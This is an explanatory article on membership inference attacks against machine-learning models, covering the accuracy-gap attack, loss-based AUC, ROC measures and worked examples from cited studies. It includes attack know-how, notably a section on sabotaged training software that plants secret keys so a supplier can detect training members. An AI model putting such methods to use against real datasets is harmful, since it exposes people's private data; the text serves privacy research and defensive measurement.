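# Membership inference attacks on machine-learning models: the train-test accuracy gap and the loss AUC as measures of leakage

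## What does it mean to infer that a record was in a model's training set?

A membership inference attack is a procedure for deciding whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training set. The attacker has the record and some access to the model, and answers "member" or "non-member". Researchers study these attacks because the answer can be private, and because a model that leaks membership may also leak other information. Some attacks are elaborate, but two much simpler quantities also give information about the leak: the gap between the model's accuracy on its training records and its accuracy on new ones, and the loss AUC, which describes how well the model's loss on each record, used alone, separates members from non-members.

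### Training, loss and overfitting

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. It has 1,000 past records, each with features (such as age, diagnosis and length of stay) and a label, "returned" or "did not return". A classifier is a function that takes the features and outputs a probability for each label. Its prediction is the label with the higher probability. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means choosing their values.

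To choose the parameters, the hospital's software measures how badly the model predicts each record's true label. This measure is called the loss. For classifiers, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. If a patient did return and the model gave "returned" a probability of 0.98, the loss is 0.02. At a probability of 0.60 it is 0.51, and at 0.10 it is 2.30. A cruder version, the 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The software averages the loss over the training records, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats until the average stops falling. The hospital wants a low loss on future patients, but nobody can calculate that, as Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*. The software therefore uses the average over known records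 instead.

A model's accuracy on its training records can differ from its accuracy on unseen records. Suppose a model is right on 990 of its 1,000 training records, a training accuracy of 99%, but on only 840 of 1,000 other patients from the same hospital, a test accuracy of 84%. The accuracy gap is then 15 percentage points. The generalisation gap is the average loss on unseen records minus the average loss on training records. A model with a large gap overfits. If the model has enough parameters, training can lower the loss by fitting quirks that hold for only one record, such as the one eighty-year-old with four diagnoses who happened not to return to the hospital. The model then gives that patient's true label a higher probability than it would have if the record had been absent, and an attacker looks for this difference. According to Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), whose paper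 *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* brought the problem to machine learning, overfitting is a common reason why models behave differently on their training data, but not the only one.

### Why membership can be sensitive

The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was in the training set can reveal something more, often because of how the developer selected the data. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends the dose of a medicine for some disease. If every training record comes from a patient with the disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals the diagnosis. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, mentions two similar cases, records from a drug trial and from an abortion clinic. Membership in the training set of the hospital's readmission model reveals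 less, only that the person was once a patient. If a training set is a random sample of the whole population, membership itself reveals almost nothing.

A membership inference attack can be useful even when nobody would care whether a particular record was in the training set. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) call it the simplest meaningful privacy attack, and therefore the easiest way to notice a leak that might also allow something worse, such as extracting training data.

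Membership inference is narrower than the everyday idea of a model "revealing" things about people. If a study establishes that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never took part. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a privacy breach, because finding such facts is the purpose of statistics. Shokri and colleagues likewise count only what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population. A practical test is whether the person would have been better off withholding the record.

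### Tracing people in published statistics

The attack comes from genetics. Studies of the genetic causes of disease used to publish how common each variant was among their patients, at hundreds of thousands of positions where people's DNA commonly differs. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that such pooled frequencies can reveal whether a particular person is in the pool, contrary to what geneticists had assumed. At each position, their method compares how far the person's DNA is from the pool's frequency and from that of a reference population of similar ancestry. Each person in the pool shifts its frequencies very slightly towards their own DNA. A single shift reveals little, but adding them up across the genome identified every contributor to mixtures of more than 40 people, including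 some who had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. The US National Institutes of Health removed its pooled files from public view on 25 August 2008 (NIH, 2008). Later tests found the method less reliable. Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tried it on 200 people who were in neither of two pools, and it wrongly placed 69% of them in one or the other, at a threshold that should have misplaced only 5%. It did reliably distinguish patients from healthy controls when the attacker already knew that a person had taken part. Ten years after removing the files, the agency made most of the results public again, and Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, knew of no participant who had been identified this way outside research meant to show that it was possible.

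Meanwhile, researchers had developed a theory of when such an attack, which they called "tracing", can work. Gaucher and colleagues credit Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, with treating it as a hypothesis test between the person having been in the pool and the person being a random member of the population. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, showed that the power of the test depends on the number of independent genome positions divided by the number of people in the pool. A ratio of about 6 is enough to find 80% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members; finding 99% with one false alarm in a million takes a ratio of about 50. They put the number of independent positions at roughly 50,000, so a pool of 1,000 people is highly vulnerable and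 a pool of 100,000 mostly is not. These results assume that the attacker knows the population's frequencies well. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, gave an attack that works even when the published statistics are considerably distorted, and that needs the data of only one other person from the same population. The attacker multiplies each of the target's attributes by the published average for that attribute, adds up the products, does the same for the other person, and answers "member" if the target's total is larger by a set margin. Against any reasonably accurate release, this exposes at least one member, provided that the number of attributes is roughly the square of the number of people.

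### The membership game

A trained model is one more summary of a dataset, and Shokri and colleagues regard their problem as essentially the geneticists' problem, with a model of unknown structure in place of a table of frequencies. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, made it precise as a game between an experimenter and an attacker:

1. The experimenter draws *n* records independently from a population. These are the training set.
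2. The experimenter trains a model on them. This is the target model.
3. The experimenter flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
4. On heads, the experimenter picks a challenge record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenge is a fresh draw from the population.
5. The attacker receives the challenge record, access to the target model, the number *n* and a description of the population, and answers "member" or "non-member". The attacker wins if the answer matches the coin.

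The fourth step matters most. Both kinds of challenge come from the same population, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either answer before consulting the model, and any success above chance must come from the model. Without this condition, success above chance would not necessarily show leakage. If the members were all patients from 2019 and the non-members all patients from 2023, an attacker could win by reading the date on the record, even if the model leaked nothing.

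When the coin lands tails, the fresh draw may happen to be a record that is also in the training set. Yeom and colleagues give the attacker no credit for recognising it. They could have excluded training records from the fresh draws, as earlier work did, but then an attacker could do better just by knowing which records are common in the population, and we would again learn nothing about the model. In realistic populations, such coincidences are too rare to matter.

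The game also averages over the choice of training set, the randomness of training, and the choice of record, so its results describe a typical member. An attacker may do hardly better than chance in the game and still recognise a handful of unusual records every time.

### Measuring how well the attacker does

Imagine 200 rounds of the game on the hospital's model, 100 with members and 100 with non-members.

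| | Attacker answers "member" | Attacker answers "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 70 | 30 |
| 100 non-members | 40 | 60 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker flags as members, here 0.70. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker flags as members, here 0.40. Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates on members and non-members, (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

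Membership advantage rescales this so that guessing gives 0 and perfect inference gives 1. Yeom and colleagues define it as twice the probability of winning the game, minus one. The coin is fair, so the attacker wins with probability ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR). Doubling and subtracting one leaves

advantage = TPR − FPR,

which is 0.30 in the example.

Unlike these figures, precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, depends on the proportion of members among the people a real attacker might test. In the table, precision is 70 out of 110, or 64%. If the same attacker tested 10,000 people of whom 100 were members, it would flag 70 people correctly and 3,960 falsely, a precision under 2%. Braun and colleagues met this problem with DNA pools. In their best trade-off, with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 21%, a positive result would be 90% likely to be correct only if the person was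 about 66% likely to be in one of the pools before the test.

Two attackers with the same advantage can also differ in how often the records they flag are actually members. Suppose a more cautious attacker than the one in the table flags 30 of the 100 members and no non-members. Both have an advantage of 0.30 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, but the cautious attacker is right about every record it flags, while the other is wrong about more than a third.

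One pair of rates is not enough to tell such attackers apart. Most attacks give each record a score, such as the negative of its loss, and the attacker answers "member" when the score is above a threshold. A strict threshold might label 20% of members and 2% of non-members as members, a moderate one 70% and 40%, and a lax one 95% and 80%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and the curve's height above that diagonal is the advantage at that threshold.

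The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a random member has a higher score than a random non-member, with ties counting half. For the three thresholds above, joined by straight lines, it is about 0.70. Because the AUC summarizes all thresholds, it can miss the same differences between attackers that advantage misses. If the attacker in the table and the cautious one each have only their single threshold, both have an AUC of exactly 0.65. To distinguish such attackers, researchers also report the TPR at a low FPR, which is the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging only, say, 0.1% of non-members.

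### What the attacker may have

The game does not define "access to the target model," and real attackers will not always have a description of the population. Published attacks differ in which of the following they require.

- Labels only. The model returns its prediction and nothing more. The attacker knows the record's true label, so can check whether the prediction is right, which amounts to knowing the 0-1 loss.
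- Confidence scores. The model returns a probability for each label. The attacker picks out the one for the true label and can compute the logarithmic loss exactly.
- Full parameters. The attacker has a copy of the model and can inspect every intermediate step of its computation on the record.
- Data from the same distribution. The attacker has other records from the population, usually with no overlap with the training set. Failing that, Shokri and colleagues showed how to synthesise substitutes from general statistics about the population, or by querying the target model itself.
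- Knowledge of the training procedure. The attacker knows the type of model and the algorithm behind it, or can at least use the same commercial training service. Together with suitable data this makes it possible to train imitations of the target, known as shadow models.

Attacks that need only the model's outputs are "black-box", and those that use the parameters are "white-box". Hu and colleagues consider black-box attacks the greater threat, even though white-box attackers have more information. They consider an attack that succeeds with predicted labels alone the most dangerous of all, because almost anyone who can query the model could carry it out. The distinction matters little to a developer who wants to know how much a model leaks, because the developer has the parameters, the data, the training code and, unlike any attacker, the list of members.

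## Why does a gap between training and test accuracy already give an attack?

An attacker who sees only the label that the hospital's readmission model predicts for a patient can still check whether that label is correct. In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker answers "member" if it is correct and "non-member" if it is not.

### The accuracy-gap attack

An attacker who tests the hospital's 1,000 training records and 1,000 other patients gets these results:

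| | Model right, attacker answers "member" | Model wrong, attacker answers "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 members | 990 | 10 |
| 1,000 non-members | 840 | 160 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the model classifies correctly, which is the training accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it classifies correctly, which is the test accuracy. Advantage is TPR minus FPR, so

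advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy,

or 0.15 for the hospital. The attacker is right about members as often as the model is right about them, and right about non-members as often as the model is wrong about them. Averaging the two success rates gives

balanced accuracy = ½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × accuracy gap,

or 0.575.

Yeom and colleagues introduced this attack. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) named it the "gap attack" in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, and Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020) call it the "baseline attack" in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*. Li and colleagues define advantage as the attack's accuracy minus one half, so their figures are half what they would be under Yeom and colleagues' definition. The attacker needs one query per record and no shadow models, and does not have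 to know the training or test accuracy. Researchers still use it as the standard comparison for attacks that use only predicted labels, as in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

The attack is a poor way to identify members. It flags 84% of the hospital's non-members, and only 54% of the people it flags are members, even when half of the people tested are members. The attacker cannot make it more cautious by tightening a threshold, because a prediction is either right or wrong. The model's mistakes are more informative than its correct predictions, since 160 of the 170 people it misclassifies are non-members. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) accordingly treats the attack as a measure of the gap rather than as a reliable way to infer membership.

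The gap between training and test accuracy is a useful measure of leakage because the attack it allows is hard to prevent and works as long as the gap remains. Some developers try to stop membership inference by withholding the model's confidence scores or making them less precise, but Li and colleagues point out that this does nothing against an attacker who uses only the predicted label.

### From right and wrong to any bounded loss

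Whether a prediction is right or wrong is the 0-1 loss, and Yeom and colleagues proved a more general result for any loss that always lies between 0 and some maximum *B*. The attacker computes the record's loss and answers "non-member" with probability loss/*B*. If *B* is 1 and the loss is 0.2, for example, the attacker answers "non-member" one time in five. The advantage of this attack is the generalisation gap divided by *B*. The proof takes three steps:

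1. TPR is one minus the chance of answering "non-member" about a member, and FPR is one minus the chance of answering "non-member" about a non-member. Advantage is therefore the chance of answering "non-member" about a non-member, minus the chance of doing so about a member.
2. For any one record, the chance of answering "non-member" is its loss divided by *B*. Over a whole group of records, it is the group's average loss divided by *B*.
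3. Advantage is therefore (average loss on unseen records − average loss on training records) / *B*, which is the generalisation gap divided by *B*.

With the 0-1 loss, *B* is 1 and the attacker never has to randomise, so this is the accuracy-gap attack. Another bounded loss is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label. If that probability averages 0.95 on members and 0.80 on non-members, some attack has an advantage of at least 0.15, even if the model classifies every record correctly. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability of the true label approaches zero, so an attacker has to cap it to use the theorem, for instance by counting every loss above 5 as 5. Dividing by a large *B* then makes the guaranteed advantage small.

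Answering "non-member" with probability loss/*B* has the same effect as drawing a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and *B* and answering "non-member" when the loss is above it. The generalisation gap divided by *B* is therefore the loss attack's advantage averaged over all thresholds in that range. At least one fixed threshold must do as well as this average, and usually some do better, so answering at random is wasteful.

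*Why Train More?* (2023) contains a version of the proof that applies to any bounded function of a model and a record, not just a loss. If we rescale the function to lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can gain an advantage equal to the difference between the function's average over models trained with the record and its average over models trained without it. The best possible attack therefore has at least this advantage. The theorem also implies that if no attack on a training method can exceed some advantage, the method's generalisation gap divided by *B* cannot exceed it either. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) uses this to show that differential privacy limits the gap. With epsilon equal to 1 and the 0-1 loss, the expected accuracy gap is at most about 46 percentage points.

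### Models that predict a number

Some models predict a quantity, such as the weekly dose of a blood thinner, instead of a label. The usual loss for them is the squared error, which has no maximum and depends on the units of measurement. Yeom and colleagues therefore measure overfitting by the ratio *r* = σ_D/σ_S, where σ_S is the standard deviation of the model's errors on training records and σ_D is the standard deviation on unseen ones. They assume that both sets of errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and that σ_D is larger than σ_S.

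Small errors are then more likely for members and large errors for non-members. An attacker who knows both curves answers "member" when the error is closer to zero than the points where the curves cross, which are at a distance of

σ_D × √(2 ln *r* / (*r*² − 1)).

The advantage is the share of members within that distance minus the share of non-members within it:

advantage = erf(*r* × √(ln *r* / (*r*² − 1))) − erf(√(ln *r* / (*r*² − 1))).

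The function erf comes from the Gaussian curve: erf(*x*/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian quantity lies within *x* standard deviations of its mean.

Suppose errors are typically twice as large on unseen records, so *r* = 2. The curves cross at 1.36σ_S, or 0.68σ_D. About 82.6% of members and 50.3% of non-members have errors smaller than this, so the advantage is about 0.32. The advantage is zero when *r* is 1 and approaches 1 as *r* grows.

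Developers often publish only one standard error, so an attacker may know σ_S but not σ_D. Using σ_S as the threshold reduces the attacker's advantage only slightly. With *r* = 2, the attacker flags 68.3% of members and 38.3% of non-members, an advantage of 0.30. Yeom and colleagues tried both attacks on linear regressions and decision trees, using gene-expression data from rats, doses of the blood thinner warfarin and Netflix ratings. The formula matched the results when the attacker knew both standard errors. The attacker who knew only σ_S did much better than the theory predicts, because real training errors cluster more tightly around zero than Gaussian errors would.

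### When members are not half of those tested

A real attacker may test many more non-members than members. Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, extended the accuracy-gap attack to this case. Let *q* be the share of members among the records the attacker tests, *p₀* the training accuracy and *p₁* the test accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a correctly classified record is a member with probability

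*qp₀* / (*qp₀* + (1 − *q*)*p₁*),

and a misclassified record is a member with probability

*q*(1 − *p₀*) / (*q*(1 − *p₀*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p₁*)).

The attacker answers "member" when the probability that the record is a member is at least one half. If *q* is one half and the model is more accurate on its training records than on other records, this is the accuracy-gap attack.

For the hospital's model, the prediction affects the attacker's best answer only when between 46% and 94% of those tested are members. Below 46%, the attacker makes the fewest mistakes by always answering "non-member", and above 94% by always answering "member". Outside this range, the prediction still changes the probability of membership, but not enough to change the answer. If 10% of those tested are members, a correct prediction raises the probability from 10% to 11.6%, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.7%.

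If the attacker answers "member" only for correctly classified records, the formula for those records also gives the attack's precision, so we can calculate it from the two accuracies and *q* without running the attack. Bentley and colleagues compared these predictions with the precision that Shokri and colleagues had measured for their shadow-model attack, which uses all of the model's confidence scores. Half of the records were members in every case. The Purchase datasets contain shopping records, which the model sorts into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 types of customer. Adult is a dataset for predicting whether a person's income is high or low.

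| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision predicted from the accuracies | Precision of the shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| Purchase-2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Purchase-10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
| Purchase-20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.561 | 0.590 |
| Purchase-50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.860 |
| Purchase-100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.603 | 0.935 |

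For Purchase-100, the predicted precision of the accuracy-gap attack is 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.659) = 0.603, far below the 0.935 that Shokri and colleagues measured for their attack. Their attack found 99.4% of members, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members, whereas the accuracy-gap attack flags 66%. Their attack's advantage is about 0.92, while the accuracy-gap attack's equals the accuracy gap, 0.34, so the difference is even larger than in precision.

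On Adult, the two figures agree, and both are close to what guessing would achieve. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of a test on 10,000 records. Shokri and colleagues also note that a model with two labels gives the attacker little information, since one probability determines the other. Their attack found no more leakage than the accuracy-gap attack did, but another attack might.

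Bentley and colleagues proved that their attack is right as often as possible for an attacker who knows only the share of members, the training and test accuracies, and whether the model classifies each record correctly. This is consistent with the result for Purchase-100, because the proof doesn't cover attackers who know more. An attacker who sees confidence scores has more information, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that even one who sees only labels can learn more by querying the model on slightly altered copies of the record.

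Bentley and colleagues tested some of this extra information on a model trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The basic attack was right 74.6% of the time. Applying it separately to each predicted label, using that label's accuracies, made no difference. Applying it separately to records on which the model was more or less confident raised the figure to 77.8%, close to the 79.3% of a shadow-model attack. The training and test accuracies alone therefore gave an attacker most of the information that the shadow-model attack could use on this model, but much less of it on Purchase-100.

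### A floor, not a ceiling

An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly has an advantage equal to the accuracy gap. If the gap is 15 points, the best attack therefore has an advantage of at least 0.15, whatever the model and however the developer trained it. If the gap is zero, this attack fails, but others may still work. For example, a model might classify every record correctly, with 99% confidence on members and 80% on non-members. Its accuracy gap is zero, but an attacker who guesses "member" when the confidence is above 90% is always right.

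An attack that uses confidence scores can do much better than the accuracy-gap attack only if members' scores differ from non-members' among the records that the model gets right, or among those it gets wrong. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* found that this difference is often very small for a single neural network but is considerable for a deep ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks.

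The model with the larger gap is not always the leakier one. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (2021) constructs an example in which the model with the smaller gap is easier to attack, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while the attacker uses the whole distribution of losses. The same happens with real models. Shokri and colleagues trained one model on Google's commercial service and another on Amazon's, using the same shopping data with 100 types of customer. The Amazon model had the larger gap, 50 points against 34, but the attack's median precision across customer types was 0.84 on the Amazon model and 0.94 on the Google model. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026), the attack identified 4.5% of the members for a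 network with a gap of 26 points and 19.6% for one with a gap of 23 points, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Leaking without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues also proved that membership inference does not require overfitting. In their proof, the training software is sabotaged. Suppose the hospital gets this software from a dishonest supplier, who never sees the data but can later query the finished model. The supplier has hidden a few secret keys in the software. For each training record and each key, the software computes an input and a label that look random to anyone without the key, then makes the model return that label for that input.

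To test whether a patient was in the training set, the supplier computes the same meaningless inputs from the patient's record and submits them to the model. If every answer matches the corresponding secret label, the patient was almost certainly a member. With three inputs and 16 possible labels, the chance that all the answers match for a non-member is 1 in 4,096. Ordinary patients' records almost never coincide with the meaningless inputs, so the sabotage hardly changes the model's accuracy on new patients.

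In the formal version, the software attaches the secret answers to an otherwise normal model. Yeom and colleagues assume that a record's features determine its label. With *k* keys and *m*-bit labels, the supplier's advantage is 1 − 2^(−*mk*), minus the small chance that a fresh draw from the population is also in the training set. The generalisation gap grows by at most *knB* × 2^(−*d*) plus that same chance, where *n* is the number of training records, *B* is the maximum loss and *d* is the number of bits in a record's features. With three keys, 10,000 records, a maximum loss of 1 and 100 bits of features, the first term of this bound is less than 10^(−25).

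A dishonest supplier would not want to attach a visible list of secret answers, so Yeom and colleagues also tried making the network memorise them. They added the meaningless records to the training data and trained image classifiers of various sizes in the usual way, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The smallest networks could not memorise enough. With the larger ones, the attacker could recognise nearly every member, and accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The attack worked about equally well on all three datasets, even though the train-test accuracy gap was under 2 points for the larger MNIST networks and at least 80 points for the larger CIFAR-100 ones. Chen and Pattabiraman later built a stronger attack of the same kind, described in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*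 (2024). It reveals nearly all members, lowers accuracy by less than 1% on average, and leaves the model looking ordinary in standard privacy tests.

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, tested whether models leak without overfitting when nobody has tampered with the training, as is the case for most developers. They searched for unusual records, which are likely to affect a model in a way that no other record would, and compared the model's output on each with the outputs of models trained without it. Among 20,000 MNIST images, they found 16 that they could identify as members with 93% precision in about three quarters of the models they attacked. On Adult, where Shokri and colleagues' attack had done no better than guessing, they found 13 people whom they could identify with 74% precision, though only in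 about 5% of the models. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found that the records still exposed in models that do not overfit are often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify images.

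## What does the AUC of per-record losses measure, and how is it computed?

The loss AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-member has a higher loss than a randomly chosen member, with ties counting as half. Unlike the accuracy gap, it can reflect differences in confidence among records that the model classifies correctly.

*LTU Attacker for Membership Inference* (Pedersen, Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which the attacker's success rate equals the AUC of the losses. An evaluator gives the attacker one training record and one held-out record, in random order, and asks which is which. The attacker names the record with the lower loss as the member, and guesses at random if the losses are equal. The attacker only has to compare the two losses, whereas an attacker who sees one record at a time has to know what counts as a low loss for this model.

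### Ranking the losses

A developer has the model, the training set and some held-out records, so the calculation is short:

1. Draw equal numbers of training records and held-out records at random.
2. Compute the finished model's loss on each one. Losses saved during training will not do, because the model was still changing.
3. Sort all the losses from lowest to highest.
4. Count the pairs in which the non-member's loss is higher than the member's, add half of the tied pairs, and divide by the total number of pairs.

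Here is an example with five members and five non-members.

| Rank | Loss | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | member |
| 2 | 0.10 | member |
| 3 | 0.15 | non-member |
| 4 | 0.20 | member |
| 5 | 0.30 | non-member |
| 6 | 0.40 | member |
| 7 | 0.60 | non-member |
| 8 | 0.90 | non-member |
| 9 | 1.50 | member |
| 10 | 2.00 | non-member |

The non-member with a loss of 0.15 has a higher loss than two members, and the one with 0.30 has a higher loss than three. Those with 0.60 and 0.90 each have a higher loss than four members, and the last has a higher loss than all five. The non-member has the higher loss in 18 of the 25 pairs, so the loss AUC is 0.72.

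With 1,000 records on each side there are a million pairs, but the ranks give the same count with much less work. The non-members' ranks add up to 3 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 10 = 33. The lowest total that five records can have is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the difference is 18 again. In general, if *R* is the sum of the non-members' ranks, *n* the number of non-members and *m* the number of members,

AUC = (*R* − *n*(*n* + 1)/2) / (*nm*).

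The samples of members and non-members do not have to be the same size, because the AUC does not depend on the proportion of members. Researchers usually make them the same size so that random guessing is right half the time, which is a simple baseline for other measures, such as an attack's accuracy.

### The accuracy gap as a coarse loss AUC

Suppose the only score available is whether each prediction is right. Let *a* be the training accuracy and *b* the test accuracy. The non-member has the higher loss when the model is right about the member and wrong about the non-member, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*). The two losses tie when the model is right about both or wrong about both, with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Counting ties as half,

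AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

The AUC of the 0-1 loss is therefore exactly one half plus half the accuracy gap. The hospital's readmission model has a gap of 15 points, so this AUC is 0.575, the same as the balanced accuracy of the accuracy-gap attack.

Suppose the model in the ten-record example chooses between two labels. It is then right whenever it gives the true label a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.693. It is right about four of the five members and three of the five non-members, so the accuracy gap is 0.2 and the AUC of the 0-1 loss is 0.60. The AUC of the logarithmic loss on the same records is 0.72. The accuracy gap is a coarser version of the loss AUC because it only separates the records the model gets right from those it gets wrong and treats all records within each group as tied, while the loss AUC uses their full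 order.

For a two-label model, the accuracy gap equals the loss attack's advantage at a threshold of 0.693, the loss when the correct label has a probability of 0.5. This is not quite true with more labels, because a prediction can be right with a probability of only 0.4 if every other label has less. The identity relating the accuracy gap to the AUC of the 0-1 loss holds for any number of labels.

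### From the AUC to the best threshold

*J* is the loss attack's advantage at its best threshold. In the example, *J* is 0.4, and thresholds in three ranges reach it. Thresholds between 0.10 and 0.15 flag two members and no non-members, those between 0.20 and 0.30 flag three members and one non-member, and those between 0.40 and 0.60 flag four members and two non-members.

The AUC limits *J*, and *J* limits the AUC. By definition, the ROC curve never rises more than *J* above the diagonal. The largest area that can fit below it is

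1 − (1 − *J*)²/2.

The lower bound needs the curve to be concave, which means that as the attacker loosens the threshold, each additional false alarm brings in fewer additional members. A concave curve lies on or above the two straight lines that join its best point to the corners, and the area under those lines is

(1 + *J*)/2.

If *J* is 0.4, the AUC is therefore between 0.70 and 0.82. Conversely, an AUC of 0.72 implies a *J* between 0.25 and 0.44.

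Real ROC curves need not be concave, and then the AUC can understate what a threshold achieves. Suppose every member has a loss of 0.1, while 60% of non-members have a loss of 0.05 and the other 40% have a loss of 1. The AUC is only 0.4, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But an attacker who answers "non-member" whenever the loss is above 0.1 has an advantage of 0.4. Without concavity, the only guarantee is that the AUC is at least *J*, and in this example the two are equal.

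The same example has a generalisation gap of 0.33, so the attack that answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the loss would also beat the ranking. Pedersen and colleagues proved that neither strategy always beats the other, because they average the loss attack's advantage differently. The generalisation gap divided by the maximum loss is that advantage averaged evenly over thresholds, while the AUC minus one half is the advantage averaged evenly over false-positive rates. A few non-members with very large losses can raise the generalisation gap a lot but hardly change the AUC.

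If both groups' losses follow Gaussian curves, the AUC has a formula. Let the means be μ_m for members and μ_n for non-members, and the standard deviations σ_m and σ_n. The difference between a random non-member's loss and a random member's is Gaussian too, so

AUC = Φ((μ_n − μ_m) / √(σ_m² + σ_n²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity is below *x*. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 1, the AUC is 0.76 and *J* is 0.38. If the means are equal, the AUC is exactly 0.5, whatever the spreads. With non-members' losses twice as spread out as members', a single threshold would still give an advantage of 0.16. An AUC of 0.5 therefore does not prove that the losses of the two groups have the same distribution.

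The formula suits some models better than others. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that losses were nearly symmetric in small language models. In image classifiers, most losses were close to zero, and non-members had a long tail of high losses. The AUC depends only on the order of the losses, so a developer can take their logarithms, or apply any other increasing function, before using the formula if the result looks more Gaussian.

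### How precise is the estimate?

If the loss carries no information about membership, the standard error of the AUC is

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

If there is no leak and the true AUC is 0.5, the standard error of the measured AUC is about 0.013 with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so a measured AUC of 0.52 would not be good evidence of a leak. The standard error is 0.041 with 100 records in each group and 0.004 with 10,000. With five it is 0.19, so the 0.72 in the example could easily be chance. When the AUC is well above 0.5, the standard error also depends on the shapes of the two loss distributions, and it is usually estimated by recomputing the AUC on random resamples of the records.

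The million pairs provide much less information than a million separate experiments would, because each record appears in 1,000 pairs. If an evaluator played Pedersen and colleagues' game 1,000 times, with two new records each time, the standard error would be 0.016 for an AUC near 0.5. Comparing every member with every non-member reduces that error only modestly.

Unlike the best threshold's advantage, the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold after seeing the data. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020), for instance, tries every possible threshold on the training and test records and reports the attack's accuracy at the best one. Some threshold will look useful by luck even if the model leaks nothing. For such a model, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test records, the best threshold has an apparent advantage of about 0.03 on average, whereas the AUC averages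 exactly 0.5. The bias shrinks as the samples grow, and it is small compared with the leakage of a model that badly overfits.

These errors concern a single trained model, and training again on different records would give a different AUC. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, distinguish a game in which the model stays fixed and only the challenge record varies from one in which the experimenter also trains a new model every round. The first game suits a developer about to release a model, while a researcher comparing training methods needs the second and has to train several models. Each run of the experiments in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) draws a random training set, trains a model, collects its losses on the records inside and outside that set, and computes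 the advantage. Repeated runs give a mean and a standard deviation.

### Why score records by their loss?

An attacker could rank records by many other quantities, such as the model's confidence in its second choice, or something computed from its parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, gave a theoretical reason for using the loss. They assumed that training is random and that it produces the parameters θ with a probability density proportional to

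exp(−(total loss of θ on the training set) / *T*).

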